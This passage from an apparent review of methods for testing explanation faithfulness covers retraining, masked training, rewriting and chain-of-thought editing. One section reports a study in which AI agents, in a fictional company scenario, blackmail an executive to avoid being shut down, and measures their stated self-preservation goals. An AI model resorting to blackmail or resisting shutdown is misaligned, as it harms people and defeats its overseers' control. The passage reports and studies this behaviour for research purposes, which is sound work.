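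They found a similar effect in image classifiers. Blurring an importance map cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, though some of the improvements were small. It also improved the score on ROAD, a later variant, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

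The likely reason is that using a blurred map removes solid patches, while using a sharp one removes scattered pixels whose neighbours still show what was there. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had an accuracy of 71% with a random half of the pixels removed, but 28% with one random rectangle of the same area removed. A method can therefore rise in the ranking by producing maps that highlight more solid patches.

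*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identifies another distortion, called the Sign issue. Many explanations give negative scores to features that lower the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a curved beak raises a network's raw score for "kite" but raises its score for "eagle" more. Because the probabilities sum to one, the beak can lower the probability of "kite". ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so the beak stays in the image, and the new network learns to use it to recognise kites.

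This may explain part of ROAR's original ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared never give negative scores, while classic SmoothGrad does.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features and removing the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. To save time, they replace full retraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that starts from the existing network. The fastest version adjusts only the last layer and takes about a hundredth of the time.

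The researchers compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets. With the top 90% of pixels removed, all three methods scored below random choice on ROAR, and Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When the researchers kept only the top 10%, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did well with ResNet-50 but hardly better than random with SwinT, a transformer network.

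Cai and colleagues take the consistent ranking as support for their tests because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first. This is weak support, because the tests are meant to check such expectations. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage, because its baseline was the same blank value that the test used for missing pixels. If only the last layer adapts, the earlier layers still receive images unlike those they were trained on.

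One of their explanations for the failure on SwinT is that effects can cancel along the path. For the function (x1 − x2)², Integrated Gradients gives both features zero at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although both affect the output. Whether this is an error depends on the data. In the two-copy example, x1 always equals x2, so the function is zero on every real input and a distributionally faithful measure could not distinguish it from a model that ignores both features.

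### Training the model on masked inputs

Developers can instead train the model they intend to use on inputs with missing parts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, recommend this for text but reject the usual argument for it. They say that a fall in a given trained model's confidence is not ambiguous, because the analyst replaced some words and that changed the output. Asking what would have happened if the training data had included such edited inputs means asking about a different model.

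Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and an analyst then replaces a word with the mask token. The explanation compares the output for the word with the output for the mask token, which never appeared in that training. The output for the mask token depends on the model's earlier training, its settings and its random seed. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they don't convey what readers expect. This argument fits the classifiers that Gemou and colleagues retrained from different starting weights, which varied much more in their responses to edits than in their accuracy.

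Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, ten times each on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros gave up to 10.45 points lower accuracy than using the mask token for BERT on film reviews. Cutting words out entirely gave up to 4.72 points lower accuracy than blocking attention for RoBERTa.

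The fifth method filled the gaps with a language model's suggestions and averaged the predictions over them. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, but that is doubtful here. A language model can fill the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" as easily as with "brilliant", and the classifier may then be marked wrong for classifying the new sentence correctly, because its prediction is compared with the old label.

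Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training example with most of its words hidden and the label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the retested removal methods nearly disappeared.

They then scored eight explanation methods on both kinds of model. The table gives the scores of five of them on SNLI, in percentage points. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for many randomly masked copies of a text. Anchors looks for words whose presence almost always leads to the same prediction. Random search tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel Local Search improves several such sets step by step.

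| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, after masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, after masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

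Lower sufficiency is better, so Anchors beat LIME on the ordinary models but lost to it after masked training. The best method was the same in both cases. Most scores got worse after masked training, which Hase and colleagues attribute to how easily unfamiliar inputs can push an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1. Another reason may be that a model trained on incomplete texts depends less on any single word.

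### What a model learns from masked inputs

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method and add a check that it worked. They object to ROAR because it requires many training runs and tests a different model. It also leaks the label because an explanation depends on the class, so the new model can infer the answer from which words are missing.

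RoBERTa's original training hides only a small share of the words, and later training for a specific task may erase what the model learned about the mask token. Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact. For each example in the other half, it hides a random share of the words, between 0% and 100%.

Madsen and colleagues use a statistical test called MaSF to check whether the masked texts have become familiar to the network. They pass randomly masked validation texts through the network and record the distribution of its internal values. They then mask test texts as an explanation directs, measure how extreme the internal values are, and combine the results into one p-value. A low p-value shows that the masked texts are unusual for the network, but Madsen and colleagues point out that a high one doesn't prove they are familiar.

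The check is useful because random masking rarely produces any particular pattern. For a text of 20 words, exactly a given set of ten is hidden in only about one masked copy in 3.9 million. The network has to generalise from other patterns, and it might do this badly for a pattern used in an explanation, such as one that hides every emotional word.

The deletion test then hides the top 10% of words, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats. The explanation counts as faithful if accuracy falls below that for random masking. On 16 classification datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on complete texts. Of nine importance measures, those that use masking were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. They had an advantage because they perform the same operation as the test, and one of them searches directly for the removal order that scores best.

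In the two-copy example, suppose we add a mask symbol and train the model with either feature or both hidden, keeping t as the correct answer. With squared error, a flexible enough model learns to return the average answer given the visible features, which is t if either copy is visible and 1/2 if neither is. The results of masking tests then don't depend on k, although the data still don't determine k.

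These outputs are the scores v(S) of conditional scoring, so masking has the same weakness with duplicate features. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate importance after each step, because x2 matters a great deal once x1 is hidden.

### Testing the tests with spoiled explanations

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) extends random masking to images and time series. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on randomly masked inputs, without using any explanation, so the masks cannot leak the label. The test removes only a random part of the features that an explanation ranks highest, and never a larger share of the input than was masked in fine-tuning.

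They also found a way to compare such tests when nobody knows the right explanation. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, and a good test should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy. The table gives each test's rank correlation with that order, with signs set so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. Grad-CAM, one of the methods whose explanations they added noise to, highlights regions using the later layers of an image network. The Boiler dataset contains sensor readings from machines with and without faults.

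| Dataset and explanation | ROAR, top features removed first | ROAR, bottom features first | F-Fidelity, top first | F-Fidelity, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
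| Boiler, Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

For Grad-CAM, when ROAR removed the top features first, it ranked noisier explanations higher. On Tiny ImageNet, removal without retraining scored 0.97, so retraining made the ranking much worse. Removing the bottom features first gave a perfect ranking on every image dataset, which supports Cai and colleagues' advice to keep the top features. The boiler data show the opposite pattern, so the advice may not hold outside images.

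F-Fidelity has the best record here, but the experiment only tested how well it ranks noisy versions of one method. Ranking different methods may be harder, because they can differ in ways that added noise doesn't reproduce, such as how patchy their maps are. F-Fidelity also runs on a fine-tuned copy of the model, so the objection about explaining a different model still applies unless the developer deploys that copy.

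### Filling the gap with realistic content

Zhu and colleagues leave the network as it is and try to make the edited images realistic. Their method, FUD, uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They

1. keep the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and replace the rest with noise;
2. let the diffusion model turn the noise into a plausible picture, restoring the kept pixels after every step;
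3. during the last 5% of the steps, push the new pixels away from the predicted class;
4. record the network's confidence in that class.

Without the third step, the generator could put back the evidence that the analyst removed. If a cat's ears are still visible, for example, it may well fill in the rest of the cat. Zhu and colleagues delay the push because the classifier's gradients mean little while the image is still mostly noise.

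The evaluation of FUD covered 11 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On ResNet-50, an off-distribution detector separated blacked-out images from real ones with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for FUD's images was 0.69, so they were more realistic, but the detector could still tell them from real ones. The model's confidence also fell more steadily as pixels were removed with FUD than when they were blacked out. FUD takes about four seconds per image, while blacking out pixels takes almost no time.

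The rankings changed a great deal. The table gives the places of five of the 11 methods.

| Method | Insertion test | Deletion test | FUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Search Attribution | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Local Attribution | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation between FUD and the insertion test is about zero. The correlation between the insertion and deletion tests is also about zero, so the older tests did not agree on a ranking either. Zhu and colleagues consider FUD's ranking more trustworthy because its images are more realistic and its curves smoother. Neither property shows that the ranking is right, and they did not run a test in which the correct order is known, like the one in F-Fidelity.

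They also consider it an advantage that FUD's images resemble the originals much more closely than those of other tests. In a removal test, this resemblance can be a fault. If the pixels an explanation selects for removal are scattered, the generator can reconstruct their colours from neighbouring pixels and restore nearly the whole photograph, much as conditional replacement restores the original value in the two-copy example.

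The push away from the predicted class also has a drawback, because it favours fillings that lower the network's confidence. A low score may therefore partly reflect how easily the network is misled. Zhu and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and don't test images that keep only the unimportant features, because the push would then "amplify adversarial effects".

### Counting only the edits that training covered

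Another proposal makes familiarity part of the definition of a good explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, who work at the company Guide Labs, call an explanation faithful for a stated set of interventions if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The explanation's scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, within a stated tolerance.
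- **Validity.** The interventions belong to a "training-supported intervention family", meaning that the developer trained the model on the edited states or explicitly prepared it for them.

By this definition, replacing words with zeros or random tokens usually fails on validity, even if the scores predict the result perfectly. Gradients usually fail on agreement when the interventions are large.

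The language model Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for masked words through its main training. For each training text, the procedure draws a rate between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability, and has the model predict the masked tokens. The model is therefore trained from the start on texts with any fraction of their tokens missing. To measure a token's influence, the analyst masks it and records the change in the output word's logit (its raw score).

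The developers trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. On average, it scored within about 10% of open models of similar size on benchmarks, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison covers the whole design, which also routes predictions through human-readable concepts, so it doesn't show how much masking alone affects performance.

Validity is easier to check than distributional faithfulness, because a developer can determine it from the training procedure. It is also a weaker guarantee, because training may include a kind of edit but almost never produce the particular edit an analyst makes, as in the example with ten of 20 words hidden.

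Whether an explanation satisfies agreement depends on which interventions the analyst lists. In the two-copy model trained with a mask symbol, hiding either feature alone doesn't change the output, so scores of zero for both features exactly predict the effect of any edit to one feature. If the list also includes hiding both features, these scores fail agreement, because their sum predicts no change but the output moves from t to 1/2.

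## Editing the prompts and written reasoning of language models

For most language models, nobody outside the developer can check whether the training data included text like a particular edited input. The training text is enormous and developers often describe it only in outline, so an analyst cannot fit a density to its distribution or list the rules it follows. The text is also so varied that changing a word or a sentence rarely produces something as clearly impossible as a pregnant man. Analysts therefore have to ask whether a person would write the edited text and, if the edit is to the model's own reasoning, whether the model would have written it.

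### Changing one attribute of a text

The simplest attribute edit replaces a name. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé had four versions that differed only in the applicant's name, which was stereotypically male or female and Black or white. Any difference in the model's answers between versions would therefore be due to the name.

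Changing only the name works as long as the rest of the text would suit any of the names. Suppose a résumé says that John captained a men's rugby team. Changing only the name to Emily creates an odd combination, and the model may respond partly to that oddity. Deleting the rugby team makes the résumé plausible but also removes evidence of leadership. The analyst must again choose between marginal and conditional replacement, this time without a table of data for estimating which details usually occur together.

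Attributes such as tone or helpfulness are harder to edit because they depend on more than a single word. An analyst can ask a language model to rewrite a text with a negative tone and change nothing else, but the model may also correct the spelling, shorten the sentences or tidy the layout. The edited text then reads naturally but differs from the original in more than tone.

### Rewriting twice

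Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it towards answers people prefer. They aim to measure how much an attribute, such as length, changes the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset would mix the effect of length with the effects of everything correlated with it. Comparing each answer with a rewritten version would mix the effect of length with the effects of other changes the rewriter makes. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to switch the attribute and then to switch it back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original's score.

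To test this, they added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel and measured the effect of starting with a vowel on the reward, which should be about zero. The rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected the typos without being asked. The table gives the reward for two of the reviews.

| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, two rewrites |
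|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, many typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The average effect over these two reviews is −1.0 with one rewrite, as if the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel, but only −0.05 with two. In the second review, the first rewrite changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to get an opening vowel, and the second changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". Both of the texts compared contain "ex-girlfriend", so the change of meaning hardly affects the difference in their scores.

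A little algebra shows when a single rewrite goes wrong. Let a be the true effect of the attribute, and let c₁ and c₀ be the average gains in reward from the rewriter's side effects on texts with and without it. A single rewrite gives a − c₁ for texts that start with the attribute and a + c₀ for those that start without it. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is

a − (c₁ − c₀)/2

The side effects cancel if they are equally large in both groups. Here they differ, because only the reviews that start with a vowel have added typos. Rewriting twice gives *a* in both groups.

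Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the amount they add to the reward must not depend on the attribute. The first assumption could easily fail for helpfulness, since asking for a more helpful answer tends to produce a longer one and asking for a less helpful answer tends to produce a shorter one. The second fails if, for example, typos lower a reward model's score for unhelpful answers but not for helpful ones.

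In the experiment with vowels, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the number of typos increased, while the other two estimates became increasingly negative. Another test treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its output, which should also be close to zero. It used reviews selected so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison of averages followed this correlation closely. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

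On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may largely result from such comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct this and other biases in an earlier model, but by RATE's estimate it improved less than it seemed to. Because the true effects are unknown, these results show that the choice of method matters but not that RATE's estimates are correct. It also takes judgement to tell whether a rewrite changed the intended attribute, and Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples.

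Double rewriting also changes the distribution of interest, because both texts being compared are in the rewriter's style. If the second assumption fails, RATE measures how the attribute affects tidy, machine-written text. This may be acceptable for a reward model, which mostly scores such text, but is less acceptable for a model that is used on customer complaints.

### Altering a step of written reasoning

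Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An experimenter can therefore stop the model, change something it has written, and let it continue. Researchers check whether the answer changes to test whether the written reasoning leads to the answer or only accompanies it.

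Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a flawed argument at the very start of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model wrote these arguments, each of which contains a subtle error and supports a particular wrong answer. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, from mathematics to law. Another language model reads each output and records its stance, meaning which answer each part supports. Han and colleagues call a model's reasoning faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

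- **Stance consistency.** With and without the insertion, the reasoning, the explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the text says what was wrong at the point where it changes course.
- **Causal influence.** The insertion changes the stance of the reasoning that follows or of the final answer.

The faithfulness score covers only problems where the inserted argument opposes the answer the model gives by itself. Across 12 open models, reasoning was faithful in 50.3% of these cases, ranging from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models did not reliably score higher. For example, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 27.5% and the smaller one scored 32.1%. Average scores were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the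 score, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, including silent corrections, in which the model drops the flawed argument without mentioning its error. Inconsistency without an insertion was comparatively rare. The low scores therefore come mainly from how models continue an argument that another model wrote, and are weaker evidence about how they use their own arguments. Under the definition, a response also counts as unfaithful if the model explains the inserted error and returns to its original answer, because neither stance has changed and so the insertion had no causal influence. One would therefore expect the lowest scores in mathematics and code, where errors are easiest to check.

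*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which the intermediate text fully determines the right answer. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight items true or false, and the score is the weighted sum of the items. In another, it predicts what a short program returns by writing down the value of each variable step by step. In the other two, it checks claims through yes-or-no questions and statements about tables through a database query. The researchers change an item, a value or part of the query, give the edited text back to the model with the original task, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

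For three of the 12 models tested, the table shows how often the answer matched the model's own intermediate text, and how often it matched both that text and the edited version.

| Model | Grading, own text | Grading, own and edited | Program output, own text | Program output, own and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 63% | 52% | 55% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 64% | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |

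The average drop across all 12 models was between 18 and 24 percentage points on three tasks and 7 points on the table task. The largest model had the largest drop on programs. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong models work out the result from the program, which is still in the prompt, instead of following the edited steps.

Suppose the program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the steps are 4 and then 8. If an experimenter changes the 4 to 5, the model must answer 10 to pass the test. But the edited step now contradicts the program, and a model that answers 8 has given the program's true output. Somov and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat such a conflict as an inconsistency in the prompt. They tried telling models that the intermediate text might have been altered and should take priority, with mixed results. For Qwen-3 8B, the strongest wording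 raised the stricter score on grading from 52% to 63% but lowered it on claims from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit worked better on grading (73%) but did not help on claims (29%).

The drop mostly disappeared when the model only had to pass the intermediate text to a tool that calculated the answer. This result is useful for building systems that let a teacher correct a grading sheet, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the sheet when it calculates the answer itself, because copying the sheet into a tool is a different task.

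Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use irrelevant facts instead of errors. For each step of the reasoning, their procedure

1. finds the group of stored facts closest in subject to the step;
2. takes the fact in that group least similar to the step, and has the model rewrite it in the step's style;
3. puts the fact in place of the step and lets the model write the rest again;
4. calculates how far the log-probability of the original answer has fallen.

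A score of 2 means the original answer has become about seven times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues then train the model on some of the altered traces, to make its answers depend more on its reasoning. They discard traces that score below 0.5, where the model typically ignored the fact or corrected itself, and those above 8, which are typically incoherent. They need both limits because the raw score reflects both the model's reliance on a step and its reaction to a strange one.

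Training raised the average score in all nine combinations of three small models and three sets of questions. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.16 to 1.71 on school mathematics and from 0.07 to 0.72 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B answered 41% of the mathematics questions correctly, while a version trained only for accuracy answered 50% correctly. That gap is larger than the reported error margins would explain.

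The training taught the models to continue from irrelevant facts, and the test inserts more of them, so a higher score could mean only that such facts now derail the models more easily. A second measure, which cuts the reasoning off before a given step and inserts nothing, helps to rule this out. It also rose in every combination, for example from 3.95 to 5.32 for Mistral on mathematics. Answering from partial reasoning may also be unusual for a model, but the model generated all the reasoning that remains.

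### What it means when an inserted step has no effect

If an inserted step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not rely on steps of that kind, or it may have rejected this one because the step was wrong or did not fit the rest of the text. Several experiments from 2026 show that models respond differently to text they did not write than to their own.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was largest in models of about 70 billion parameters and absent in models of about 2 billion and in models without chat training. Part of the cause is an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token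 was, which raises the entropy of what follows. An unexpected inserted sentence can therefore make a model less certain regardless of what the sentence says.

These reactions need not appear in the text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word as the model was writing. When the replacement was "canoe", one model asked for the capital of Australia began with "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself. In all 19 models tested, the tokens after a replacement were on average harder for the model to predict than those in an undisturbed answer. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and 12% to 48% still contained the right answer. Fewer than one in a thousand mentioned the substitution. This edit is much cruder than rewriting an argument, but the results show that experimenters can't assume an edit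 had no effect just because the model didn't mention it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of foreign style from those of unwelcome content. They collected harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the other option. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice or hedged in 49% of cases. When asked afterwards, it identified the inserted text as not its own in 35% of cases, and it never said this about text it had written. In a quarter of cases, it resisted the insertion but then accepted the text as its own.

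Further tests changed style and content separately. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while a mismatch with their preference mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer. Imitating a model's style may therefore stop it from flagging an edit without making it follow the edit. Some null results are also informative, since a model that reads a well-written argument for blockbusters and still chooses independent games may have a robust preference. The experimenter needs a comparison with text the model could have written at that point.

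### Sampling the altered step from the model

Macar and colleagues get such text from the model itself. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. To test the effect of doubt, for example, they keep the reasoning up to some point unchanged, have the model write many alternatives for the next sentence, select those that express doubt, and let the model continue from each.

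Macar and colleagues' main test is a fictional scenario in which an AI agent at a company reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and will shut the agent down at 5 p.m. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted sentences that might prevent it, such as doubts or ethical concerns. On average, the blackmail rate changed little when these sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or had been written by the same model elsewhere, so an inserted sentence has to fit the surrounding reasoning as well as come from the same model. Sentences resampled from the model at that point in its reasoning had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

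They also recorded what happened immediately after each insertion, in this scenario and in mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
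| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less often than the others, but they changed its immediate plan only slightly more often. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often, and handwritten sentences changed its plan most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. On-policy text therefore doesn't always have the larger effect, so an experimenter can't assume that an off-policy sentence understates the effect.

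In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences may have worked better than handwritten ones partly because they were more specific, and not only because they were more familiar to the model. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", referred to the plan the model had just described. Macar and colleagues found that choosing insertions with the help of the model's own token probabilities did not match resampling, which fits both this explanation and theirs.

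Resampling can also measure the effect of a sentence the model has already written. The experimenter regenerates the text from that sentence onwards 100 times, keeps the runs in which the new sentence means something different, and compares their outcomes with those of runs that keep the original. However, models often repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, much as a correlated feature can replace a shuffled one. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer reappears, and call the number of attempts the idea's resilience.

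Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", took about one to four attempts to remove in all four models. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a decision with two outcomes, 0.002 is roughly the difference between blackmail in 60% and in 57% of runs. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, partly because the measure keeps only runs in which the idea never returns, and a run that never mentions threatening the executive will rarely end in a threat. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't take it as proof that the motive is absent, since a model may represent it without writing it down. But text foreign to the model cannot explain the null finding, because the model wrote all the text.

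They used the same approach on the résumés, generating 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, resampling once from every sentence, and grouping similar sentences. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points, and a remark that one applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men (a correlation of 0.25), in line with the bias in the final decisions. The reasoning almost never mentions race or gender, so editing the name and analysing the text that follows gives more information than doing either alone.

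Even if the model wrote every word, the experimenter needs the right comparison. Researchers commonly cut a chain of thought at several points, sample continuations from each, and identify a breakthrough where the success rate jumps. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) extends this method by tracking the probabilities of all the competing answers, and finds that traces with similar accuracy and uncertainty can reach their answers in different ways. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that the success rate may jump only because the remaining work now fits within the continuation's length limit. The remedy is to compare each continuation with a fresh attempt that may use as many tokens as the partial reasoning and its continuation combined.

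Bulut applied this control to 89 mathematics problems and two small models. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model had partial reasoning that provided something a fresh attempt of moderate length could not. In the nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, continuing from the partial reasoning always beat starting again, by a median of 31 percentage points. But in 11 of 13 cases a longer fresh attempt also reached the required success rate, so the partial reasoning mostly saved computation.

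### Steps that the model almost never takes

Resampling has the same limit as weighting in causal inference, which needs every treatment to occur in every kind of patient. If a model expresses ethical doubt in one continuation out of 10,000, 100 samples have a 1% chance of containing an example, and an experimenter who needs 50 examples would have to generate about half a million continuations. No number of samples is enough if the model never takes the step being studied. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the method's main limitation, and they chose Qwen3-8B for the résumé study because its answers varied.

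Whether this limit matters depends on the distribution of interest. Steps a model never takes are irrelevant to what drives its decisions in ordinary use. But as in stress testing, the experimenter should include the unusual inputs she expects, such as a doctor's corrections to the model's checklist or an attacker's changes to its reasoning. A null result is then easy to interpret, because it means the edit doesn't work.

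*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a robot controller that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Swapping an object in the instruction often made the robot fail at the intended task. With the altered instruction still in place, replacing the reasoning with a version that named the right object raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Swapping the object only in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. In both cases, the controller acted on inserted reasoning that it had not written.

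## Replacing activations inside a network

Editing the activations that one layer passes to the next requires access to the model's weights, unlike editing its written reasoning. These activations are inputs to later layers, so the problem with edited inputs recurs inside the network. Training determines how those layers respond to activations that real inputs produce, but only partly determines how they respond to others. For example, if two units always carry the same number t, the next layer can compute f_k for any k, and the effect of changing only one unit depends on k.

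Distributional influence needs no replacement values because it takes derivatives at activations from real inputs. Researchers who want to see the effect of a large change usually replace activations instead.

### Zeros, averages and values from another run

Activation patching means replacing part of a network's internal state during a run with values from elsewhere and observing the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate it with landmarks. The researcher

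1. runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as a layer's output;
2. runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", putting the stored activation in place of the component's own;
3. checks whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If replacing a component's activations changes the model's answer about where a landmark is, the component probably helps the model recall landmark locations. Researchers also use ablation, which replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, to find out what the network does without that component.

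Replacing activations with zeros usually departs furthest from natural activations, because a whole layer's output is hardly ever zero on real inputs. Nadaf (2026) describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution "by construction" in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. An average activation is typical in each coordinate, but there may be no input that produces it. For example, if the natural activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle.

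A value taken from a run on a second input is one the component really produces, but whether the whole internal state is natural depends on how much of it the researcher replaces. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that replacing a layer's output at every position gives the later layers exactly what they would receive from the second input, so the model produces the second input's output. Replacing less creates a mixture of the two runs. In one test, they changed the sentiment of a film review by replacing the internal states at only two words, an adjective and a verb. At two layers of Pythia-410m, this moved the output about 20% further than replacing the states for the entire review.

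Mixtures can also be inconsistent at a single word. Nadaf's library takes a component's outputs from a run on a rejected answer and copies them, position by position, into a run on the preferred answer. For one pair of answers, copying the outputs of the first MLP (a block of ordinary neurons) changed the reward by 30.3, while the average reward gap between the two answers in such pairs was 6.4. Nadaf's explanation is that later layers cannot make up for damage to an early one. But the later layers also received the embedding of one word together with the MLP's output for a different word, a combination no text would produce.

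### Swapping coordinates between natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that for nearly every shape that natural activations could fill, some swaps of coordinates between them produce an unnatural one. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

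√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

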